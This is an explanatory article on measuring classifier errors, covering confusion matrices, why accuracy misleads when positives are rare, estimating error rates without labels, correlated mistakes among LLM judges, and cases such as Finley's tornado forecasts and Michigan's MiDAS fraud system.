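# Why classifier errors go unnoticed on unlabelled data, and how labelled answer sets reveal them

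## The four possible outcomes and what it takes to count them

A classifier is any procedure that assigns cases to categories. It can be a fixed rule (refer every tax return with a deduction above a certain sum), a statistical model fitted to past cases, or a large language model prompted to check whether a text contains a threat. Hospitals use classifiers to read scans, and welfare offices use them to pick claims for investigation. AI developers use language models to grade the output of other AI systems, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. The simplest classifiers have two categories. They flag the cases they classify as positive, meaning those with the feature of interest, and leave the rest unflagged. The word "positive" implies no approval, so a scan with a tumour is positive when the classifier is looking for tumours.

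Some outputs are wrong, but they look exactly like right ones. The database records a flag on a harmless message the same way as a flag on a dangerous one. To tell the two apart, somebody has to find out whether the message was actually dangerous.

The correct category of a case is its ground truth. A label is a recorded judgement of what that category is. The glossary of the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, lists "ground truth" as a synonym of "reference standard", which it defines as the "best available method for establishing or measuring the true state" of a thing. A biopsy or the agreed view of several specialists is reliable enough to measure a classifier against, but either can be mistaken, and then the label is wrong. Medical researchers used to speak of a "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* recounts that doubts about the validity of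 these standards have led more and more of them to say "reference standard" instead.

Each case is actually positive or negative, and the classifier either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a positive case that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a negative case that it flags. A false negative, or miss, is a positive case that it does not flag. A true negative is a negative case that it does not flag.

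Suppose a company checks 100,000 conversations with its chat assistant for harmful advice, and the assistant gave harmful advice in 1,000 of them. The company's classifier flags 80% of those 1,000 and leaves 98% of the other 99,000 unflagged.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 true positives | 1,980 false positives | 2,780 |
| Unflagged | 200 misses | 97,020 true negatives | 97,220 |
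| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Machine-learning researchers call such a table a confusion matrix, and statisticians call it a contingency table.

### Measures of error

The usual measures of a classifier's errors are fractions calculated from the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Formula | In words | In the example |
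|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all cases | the share of all cases that are truly positive | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged | 97,020 / 99,000 = 98% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | the share of flagged cases that are truly positive | 800 / 2,780 = 28.8% |
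| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | the share of all cases that it sorts correctly | 97,820 / 100,000 = 97.8% |

The miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity, here 20%, and the false positive rate is 100% minus specificity, here 2%. Doctors call precision the positive predictive value, and they pair it with the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative. That share is 99.8% in the example, even though a fifth of the harmful conversations went unflagged.

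Most confusion about these measures comes from the denominator. The same 800 conversations are 80% of everything harmful (sensitivity) and 29% of everything flagged (precision). Somebody who wants to know how much harmful advice the classifier misses needs the sensitivity. A reviewer who reads the flagged conversations will notice the low precision, because about seven in ten are harmless. The 1,980 false positives are likewise 2% of the harmless conversations and 71% of the flagged ones.

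Readers often have to work out which denominator a published figure uses. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force gave its false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces scanned, or roughly ten false alerts. Since almost everyone who walks past a camera is not on the watchlist, this is very nearly a false positive rate. Calculating how often an alert was wrong would require dividing the number of false alerts by the total number of alerts.

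Precision also depends on how common positives are. Written out in terms of the other measures, it is

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)).

Suppose the company's classifier keeps its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98%, but harmful advice turns up in 10% of conversations instead of 1%. Precision rises from 29% to 82%. If harmful advice turns up in only one conversation in a thousand, precision falls to about 4%, because there are more harmless conversations for each harmful one and the classifier still wrongly flags 2% of them. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, ran the same calculation for a classifier with sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. Precision fell from 0.889 when half the cases were positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand was. Because precision depends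 so heavily on how common positive cases are, medical researchers prefer to describe a test by its sensitivity and specificity, which *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls generally stable for a given test. Sensitivity can still fall if a classifier is given harder cases.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Many classifiers compute a score for each case and flag every case whose score exceeds a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold also sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Baygin and colleagues compared several thresholds on one set of scores, in a constructed test of 2,000 cases, a tenth of them positive. At a threshold of 0.568, sensitivity was 78% and precision 70%. At 0.280, sensitivity was 95% and precision 35%. Which threshold is better depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If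 a miss does twenty times the damage of a false alarm, the total damage per 1,000 cases was 274 units at the lower threshold and 473.5 at the higher one.

### Why accuracy misleads when positives are rare

Accuracy, the measure most people ask for first, is close to useless when positives are rare. The company's classifier sorts 97.8% of conversations correctly. A rule that never flags anything would score higher, at 99%, because it gets all 99,000 harmless conversations right, even though it misses all 1,000 harmful ones.

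The arithmetic behind this is short. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each category is:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

At a prevalence of 1%, sensitivity has a weight of only one hundredth in accuracy. If the classifier found all 200 of the conversations it now misses, its accuracy would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Each true positive is a case that the classifier gets right and the never-flag rule gets wrong, and each false positive is the reverse. The classifier is therefore more accurate than the never-flag rule only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above one half. Here it has 800 true positives and 1,980 false positives, so it gets 1,180 fewer cases right than the never-flag rule, and its accuracy is 97.8% rather than 99%.

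In spring 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental forecasts, district by district, of whether conditions favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results. Finley predicted a tornado in 100 of 2,803 forecasts and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes occurred when he had predicted none, and his remaining 2,680 forecasts of no tornado were correct. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert argued that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare. Finley's sensitivity of 55% and precision of 28% are less flattering than his overall score but far more informative. They are not bad results, given that tornadoes occurred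 in fewer than one in fifty of his forecast periods.

That same November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed to fix this by subtracting the false positive rate from the sensitivity. Statisticians now call this measure Youden's J. Finley scores 0.52 on it, and the never-flag rule scores zero. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives the same information on a different scale, where the never-flag rule scores 50% and the company's classifier scores 89%.

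The choice of measure can determine which classifier an organisation adopts. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two LLM judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy, by 90% to 85%, and on F1, a popular average of precision and recall that ignores true negatives. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%.

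Collot and colleagues consider Judge A the correct choice, and they are right for their purpose, which is to compare how often different AI models misbehave. An imperfect judge multiplies the true difference between two models by Youden's J, so a real gap of ten percentage points would appear as about six with Judge A and about five with Judge B. But balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which is itself a judgement about how much each matters. A team that has to read every flagged response might reasonably accept 16 more misses to avoid 64 false alarms. It is safer to report sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence in the test separately, so that readers can decide how much each kind of error matters to them.

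### Where the true categories come from

All of these calculations require a completed table, and to complete his, Finley had to find out whether tornadoes had occurred. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel-shaped cloud had clearly passed through the district during the forecast period, and he relied on reports from more than 800 stations. Murphy notes that Finley considered these reports inadequate for the territory and still incomplete when he wrote. If a tornado went unreported, a correct forecast would have been counted as a false alarm, or a miss as one of the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado.

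Developers know the true categories of some cases but not others. Training data are the cases they use to build the classifier. Held-out data are labelled cases that they keep apart from training and tuning and use to measure the classifier's errors; a set of such cases is an answer set. Deployment data are the cases the classifier is used on in practice, and they are usually unlabelled. The vocabulary varies. In the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, "validation data" are the cases developers use to tune a system, and "testing data" are those that provide an independent evaluation. The FDA mostly avoids "validation" in this sense because the word has a separate meaning in its regulations.

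Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers tested a classifier on and the cases it is used on. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead compares training with deployment, but the practical concern is similar. In medicine, the FDA's examples include changes in patient demographics, disease trends and how clinics collect data.

In use, the company with the 100,000 conversations has only the right-hand column of the table, 2,780 flagged and 97,220 unflagged. Every measure defined above needs at least one number from inside the table or from its bottom row, and all of those depend on the true categories. Precision comes closest to being computable, since its denominator is the number of flagged cases, but its numerator is the 800 correctly flagged cases, which nobody has yet separated from the other 1,980. The company cannot work out the missing numbers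 from the two totals, because many different tables add up to them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, make the same division in their mathematics. Their test data give only the share of responses that the LLM judge marks as correct, and the true labels exist only in a second, smaller set that people have also judged.

Organisations that check their flagged cases can fill in the top row. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of the force's use of live facial recognition, does this for each deployment. In Ilford on 6 January 2026, the system compared an estimated 18,285 passing faces with a watchlist of 16,843 and raised 12 alerts, all of which officers confirmed as true, so precision that day was 100%. The log has columns for true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but none for people on the watchlist who walked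 past without an alert, so the sensitivity is unknown. Measuring sensitivity takes a test in which the testers know who is on the list. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes one that the National Physical Laboratory ran on a facial recognition algorithm for British police. It measured how often the algorithm correctly identified people who were on the watchlist and how often it wrongly identified people who were not.

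## Why a classifier's outputs do not reveal its own error rate

Suppose the chat assistant gave harmful advice in 5,000 of the company's 100,000 conversations instead of 1,000, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 36.6% and a specificity of 99%. The classifier then flags 1,830 harmful conversations and 950 harmless ones, for a total of 2,780, the same as in the original example.

| | World A (the original example) | World B |
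|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flags | 2,780 | 2,780 |
| True positives | 800 | 1,830 |
| False positives | 1,980 | 950 |
| Misses | 200 | 3,170 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 36.6% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 95.9% |

The company has the same counts in both worlds, although the classifier misses almost sixteen times as many harmful conversations in World B. Only one equation connects those counts to the quantities the company wants:

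share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

The company knows the left-hand side, 2.78%, but none of the three quantities on the right. Learning one of them from another source would still leave two unknown. If an outside investigation found that exactly 1,000 conversations were harmful, the classifier could have flagged all of them and raised 1,780 false alarms, or flagged none of them and raised 2,780.

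More detailed records alone would not distinguish the two worlds, because the classifier's scores, the lengths of the conversations and the times of day could be the same in both. The texts would differ, but somebody would have to read and label them to find out which are harmful. Labelling only the 2,780 flagged conversations would distinguish World A from World B, because the classifier's precision differs between them, but it would not show how many of the other 97,220 are harmful.

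### What has to stay the same

Most organisations know more than their own counts, because they tested the classifier on labelled cases before using it. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) worked out when an analyst can use such a test to calculate accuracy on new, unlabelled cases. They assume the analyst knows exactly how common each kind of case is in both the labelled and the new data, and how often each kind was positive in the labelled data. The only thing the analyst does not know is how often each kind is positive in the new data.

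They show that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the new data is identifiable only if those missing probabilities are. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the available information. The proof starts with two sets of label probabilities that both fit everything the analyst knows but differ for some kinds of case. It then constructs a classifier that outputs "negative" wherever the first set makes a positive more likely than the second does, and "positive" wherever the first set makes it less likely. This classifier has a strictly higher error rate under the first set than under the second, and unlabelled data cannot show which set is true. Other classifiers may have the same error rate under both sets, because the differences can cancel out. But a method meant to work for any classifier needs the label probabilities, and anyone who had those could build the best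 possible classifier from them.

An analyst can supply the missing information by making an assumption, and two are common. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but each kind of case is positive as often as before. For example, the company's users might start asking more about medicines while the share of medicine conversations that are harmful stays the same. The labelled data must also contain every kind of case that occurs in the new data. Under label shift, the prevalence changes, but positive and negative cases each look the same as before. That would happen if a faulty update made the assistant give its usual sorts of harmful advice three times as often. Under either assumption, the analyst can estimate accuracy by weighting each old labelled case by how much more or less common such cases have become.

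The same data can fit both assumptions and yield a different error rate under each. Suppose the company's reviewers labelled one month's conversations and got the figures in World A. The next month, nobody labels any conversations, and the classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000.

If this is a label shift, sensitivity is still 80% and specificity still 98%. The equation above then gives 3,846 harmful conversations, of which the classifier missed 769, along with 1,923 false alarms. Suppose instead that it is a covariate shift, and that the flag is the only feature of a conversation the company has on record. Then 28.8% of flagged conversations and 0.2% of unflagged ones are harmful, the same as before. That gives 1,634 harmful conversations, 195 misses and 3,561 false alarms. The overall error rate is 2.7% on the first assumption and 3.8% on the second, but the first gives about four times as many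 misses.

Garg and colleagues give a continuous version of the same problem. Each case has one measurement, and the measurements of negative and positive cases form two overlapping bell curves with different centres. The new data contain the two categories in different proportions from the labelled data. A method that estimates the error rate correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Garg and colleagues state this for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The error rate is the same under both shifts if the two categories are equally common in the labelled data and the cut-off lies exactly halfway between the curves.

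### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods nevertheless estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases, and each depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same. The simplest uses the confidence, a number between 0 and 1, that many classifiers attach to each output. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.9. The analyst averages the confidence over the new cases, and an average of 0.93 gives an estimated accuracy of 93%.

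This estimate is sound if the classifier is calibrated on the new cases. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that the estimate is then right on average and approaches the true accuracy as the number of cases grows. They also derive a margin of error by treating whether each output is correct as a coin toss with its own probability.

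If the classifier's scores were calibrated, the company could estimate the number of misses by adding up the probabilities of harm over all the unflagged conversations. The total should be about 200 in World A and 3,170 in World B. But the scores can be the same in both worlds, and then they are calibrated in at most one of them, so the company needs labels to find out whether its scores are calibrated.

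Developers calibrate a classifier by comparing its scores with labels on held-out cases and adjusting the scores to fit. The adjustment may not suit later cases. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to repair this with a method called PAPE:

1. Train a second classifier to tell the old labelled cases from the new unlabelled ones. Its output shows how much more or less common each sort of case has become.
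2. Calibrate the scores again on the old labelled cases, giving more weight to the sorts that have become more common.
3. Apply the adjusted scores to the new cases, and calculate the expected accuracy, or any other measure, from them.

They show that the error in the estimated accuracy is at most the remaining calibration error. Their abstract says the method makes no assumptions about the nature of the shift, but the proof assumes covariate shift. If conversations of a given sort have become more harmful, the weighted calibration relies on outdated labels.

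Kivimäki and colleagues tested how well average confidence estimates accuracy under favourable conditions. They generated artificial cases with two features, trained seven kinds of classifier on them, and then raised the share of hard cases in steps while keeping the relation between features and categories fixed. Each estimate used 500 unlabelled cases. Where the best boundary between the categories was a straight line, calibrated average confidence was off by 1.3 percentage points on average. Where the best boundary was curved, it was off by 4.2 points on average, but the error varied widely between classifiers. For two kinds of classifier built from many small decision trees, the estimate stayed within about one point at every degree of shift. The accuracy of logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, close to chance, and the estimate missed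 almost all of this fall, with an error of 26.8 points.

Across all these runs, the error in the accuracy estimates from calibrated average confidence was almost perfectly correlated with the calibration error (0.98 in one set of runs and 0.99 in the other). Estimating accuracy this way is therefore about as hard as keeping the classifier calibrated, and nobody can check calibration on new cases without labels for them.

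All of this concerns covariate shift. Kivimäki and colleagues call a change in how often a given kind of case is positive "concept shift". They accept that no confidence-based method can handle it and that there is no reliable way to detect it without labels. They used artificial data partly because they knew of only one benchmark of real shifts in tabular data, and every dataset in it contained concept shift.

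#### Thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not need calibrated scores. The analyst sets a confidence threshold so that the share of outputs below it on the labelled data equals the classifier's error rate on that data. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the labelled cases, the analyst sets the threshold so that 10% of outputs fall below it. If 18% of outputs on the new data fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

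Some outputs above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right. The threshold is chosen so that these two groups are the same size on the labelled data, and the estimate is good as long as they stay equal on the new data.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text whose true categories they knew but withheld from the estimators. They compared it with average confidence and with a variant, difference of confidences, which subtracts the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on labelled data. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, after calibration on the labelled data.

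| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural shift | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Inanimate objects, same subtypes as in training | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Inanimate objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three methods in each of these comparisons, and it did very well on the ImageNet photographs. The last row covers familiar categories of object, but with subtypes that were missing from the training data. For example, a classifier might learn "chair" from office chairs and then be given deckchairs. All three methods failed badly on this row, and organisations are least likely to anticipate this kind of change.

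The ranking does not carry over to other settings either. In experiments by Kivimäki and colleagues, ATC did worse than average confidence overall. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can produce only a few distinct confidence values, ATC's estimate was off by 22 points before any shift, or about 10 after calibration. With simulated, perfectly calibrated scores, ATC underestimated accuracy by more as the shift grew. An organisation has to compare the estimates with labelled results to find out which method suits its own data.

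When positives are rare, even a good estimate of accuracy reveals little about how many positives a classifier misses. Worlds A and B differ by 43 percentage points in sensitivity but by only 1.9 points in accuracy. An estimator with a typical error of two points would count as a success in most of these tests, but it could not distinguish the two worlds.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If two classifiers with two categories disagree about a case, one of them is wrong, and it takes no label to see that. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show how far this can go. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e1 and e2 are their error rates and e12 is the rate at which both are wrong on the same case, their agreement rate is

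a = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2 × e12.

Anyone can measure a on unlabelled cases. Now assume that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one classifier is no more likely on cases where the other is mistaken. Then e12 is simply e1 × e2, and the equation becomes

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e1) × (1 − 2e2).

One pair of classifiers gives one equation with two unknowns. Three classifiers form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns, and those have a solution. Suppose that the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Write u1 for 1 − 2e1, and likewise u2 and u3. The equations are then

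u1 × u2 = 0.48, u1 × u3 = 0.32, u2 × u3 = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives u1² = 0.64, so u1 is 0.8 and e1 is 10%. The other two error rates are then 20% and 30%, and the calculation uses no labels.

A second solution has u1 = −0.8, which gives error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Three classifiers that are usually wrong agree with each other exactly as often as three that are usually right, so the analyst has to assume that all of them beat chance. That assumption is normally safe, but it is easy to meet when positives are rare, because even a rule that never flags anything then beats chance on overall accuracy.

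Independence is much harder to justify. If three classifiers are all wrong on the same 20% of cases and right on the rest, they always agree, so every estimated error rate is zero. Partial overlap also makes the estimates too low. If each classifier has an error rate of 20%, with half of its errors on cases that all three get wrong and the other half independent, each pair agrees on 82.2% of cases and the equations give an error rate of just under 10%. That is roughly the rate of the errors the classifiers make separately, because the method misses the ones they share.

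Some overlap between two classifiers' errors is almost unavoidable when one category is harder than the other. If two classifiers each had the sensitivity and specificity of World A, and their errors were independent within the harmful conversations and within the harmless ones, both would still be wrong on about 80 conversations in 100,000. Full independence would give 48. The number is higher because each classifier gets a fifth of the harmful conversations wrong but only a fiftieth of the harmless ones.

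Platanios and colleagues tested the independence assumption on data from NELL, a system that learned facts from web pages. Its classifiers decided whether a noun phrase named a particular kind of thing, such as a river or a vegetable. The developers tried to keep the classifiers' errors independent by having one use spelling, another the verbs that accompanied the phrase, and another the adjectives. With three of these classifiers, the error rates calculated from the independence equations were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some came out below zero or above one half. On labelled data, pairs of classifiers erred together several times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

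Without the assumption that classifiers err independently, there are too few equations to solve for their error rates. Three classifiers have seven unknown error rates (one for each classifier, one for each pair and one for all three together) but only four agreement rates. The shortfall always equals the number of classifiers. Platanios and colleagues therefore choose, among all the error rates that fit the observed agreements, the set closest to independence. With four NELL classifiers, their estimates came within 0.5 points of the true error rates on average. On a second problem, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. The method can work well, but agreement rates cannot show that the solution it chooses is the true one.

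A simpler version trains two copies of one model from different random starting points and uses how often they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. In tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by 6 points on the ImageNet photographs, 18 on the Amazon reviews and 30 on the new subtypes of object.

### How far the errors of language models coincide

Organisations that let one language model check another rely on agreement in the same way, usually without equations. When the checking model accepts an output, nobody checks it further. The value of this check depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

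Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will be accepted by both. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model makes every error the better one makes.

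Gorbett and colleagues also show how much an analyst can establish without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must have made a mistake. If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake, so the rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for their shared error rate. Unlabelled verdicts cannot support a higher minimum, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent, and an analyst without labels cannot distinguish their verdicts from correct ones.

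The minimum error rate revealed by contradictions was well below the true rate. The study tested 15 models with openly available weights on several collections of claims. In three of these collections, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions exposed only 2% to 11%. For simple factual statements, the false share was below 3%. The models had to answer yes or no immediately, without written reasoning, so models that reason first may do better.

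A common remedy is to choose a checking model from a different developer. In a second part of their study, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations and compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models come from different families is a poor guide to whether they err independently.

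Surveys of many more models also find a large overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, models will have a larger share of their errors in common as they improve.

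Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models will both be marked as failing a question whose recorded answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found this an unlikely explanation for the high correlation among their own classifiers, because the correlation was strong on carefully curated statements with almost no labelling errors.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models less accurate than this judge scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low.

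Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics,

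effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c),

where k is the number of judges and c the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring it above 2.6.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The exact figures depend on the items. Kohli drew a third of them from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" are answers that differ from a narrow human majority. But the panel was also equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on three other tasks, including one on which it was right 93% of the time.

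*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* is a 2026 benchmark of questions with settled answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not reliably select it. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%.

### Adding a few labels

A small number of labels can make unlabelled data much more useful. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses both. Positive cases tend to receive high scores and negative cases low ones, so the scores form two overlapping clusters. Unlabelled cases show where the clusters lie and how large they are, and a few labelled ones show which cluster is which. The method then uses the scores of several classifiers together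 to give each unlabelled case a probability of being positive, and calculates accuracy from those probabilities.

With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the estimated accuracy differed from the true accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points, across tasks that included hospital admissions and toxic comments. The next best method was off by 3.4 points. Using the 20 labels alone gave an error 5.6 times as large. That ratio fell to 3.0 with 50 labels and 1.6 with 100, because by then the labels gave a fair estimate on their own. For classifiers built on language models, the ratio was smaller, averaging 2.3.

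These results assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same source, so the method does not protect against a shift between them. It may also work poorly when positives are very rare. If the company labelled a random sample of 20 conversations from World A, it would have no harmful examples about four times in five.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if an LLM judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. It also matters which outputs are labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a team that measures a judge's errors once and applies the same correction to every model it compares can rank two models in the wrong order, with high apparent confidence.

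## Which errors come to light in ordinary use and which stay hidden

A company that never tests its classifier still learns about some errors, because staff read the flagged conversations, users complain, and the company occasionally hears that someone has been harmed. These sources reveal the correct label for some cases, but which cases they cover depends largely on how the classifier labelled them.

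### Review of flagged cases

Most organisations look at what they flag, because a flag usually calls for some action. If the company's reviewers read all 2,780 flagged conversations and judge them correctly, they find 800 harmful ones and 1,980 harmless ones. These counts fill the top row of the outcome table and give a precision of 28.8%. The bottom row stays empty however carefully they read, because a miss is a harmful conversation that was not flagged.

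Reviewers read only the conversations that the classifier flags, so they see false alarms every day and never see a miss. If they complain and the engineers raise the threshold, precision will probably improve and the change will look like a success. Any extra misses will go unnoticed because nobody reads the unflagged conversations.

In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a language model classified 35,618 LinkedIn job postings by whether they offered remote work. Compared with the employers' own entries, it produced about 300 apparent false alarms, but in 86% of them the text did offer remote work and the employer's entry was wrong. Anyone who checked only the flagged postings would have rated the classifier very highly, even though it missed 55% of the remote jobs.

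The remote jobs the model missed also paid about 8% more than otherwise similar ones it caught. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings are more often for better-paid jobs. Using the model's flags, Farahat estimated that remote jobs pay about 9% more than other jobs. After an audit of both flagged and unflagged postings, the corrected estimate was about 15%. Running the model on ten times as many postings would not have fixed this error, because the model would still have missed the same kind of job.

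### Complaints and appeals

People affected by a decision can report errors that no reviewer was looking for, but only if they know about the decision, realise it is wrong and have some way to contest it. Most people who appeal were harmed by a flag, so appeals fill part of the top row. A successful appeal usually reveals a false positive, and an unsuccessful one usually reveals a true positive.

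Misses produce fewer complaints, because the person concerned often benefits. A claimant whose fraud goes unnoticed has no reason to report it. The chat company is more likely to hear about its misses, because a user harmed by the advice has a reason to complain. But someone who follows bad advice about a medicine may never find out that it was bad.

Contested flags are not a random sample of all flags, because an appeal takes time and often a lawyer, and people with strong cases have more reason to try. The share of appeals that succeed is therefore a poor estimate of the share of flags that are wrong, and a lack of appeals is weak evidence that the flags are right.

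### The Michigan fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process benefit claims and detect fraud. The number of people suspected of fraud was soon five times the average under the old system (Charette 2018, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*). The agency called MiDAS a success, partly because it was finding fraud that the old system had missed. But a large number of false alarms could equally explain the increase, and the count alone could not show which explanation was right.

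The rules that produced the flags were crude. Claimants under suspicion received a questionnaire, and failure to return it led to a fraud finding, as an appeals court opinion on FindLaw recounts. MiDAS had no means of determining intent. The federal trial court's opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (E.D. Mich., 2020) nevertheless describes how certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant also stated that any false information was unintentional.

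Another rule spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks spent unemployed. The penalty for fraud was four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Charette reports that unemployment lawyers noticed a huge spike in appeals from people accused of fraud and saw one accusation after another thrown out. A state auditor's review in February 2016 found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But most of the accused did not appeal. The agency later counted 4,955 cases resolved by appeal and 62,784 others in which the accused had not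 appealed.

Many of them may not have learned of the accusation in time to appeal. According to the same Open Minds report, the auditor found that the agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to people MiDAS accused, which kept them from filing timely appeals. When the agency settled a lawsuit in 2017, it agreed to send fraud determinations by mail as well as email (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017).

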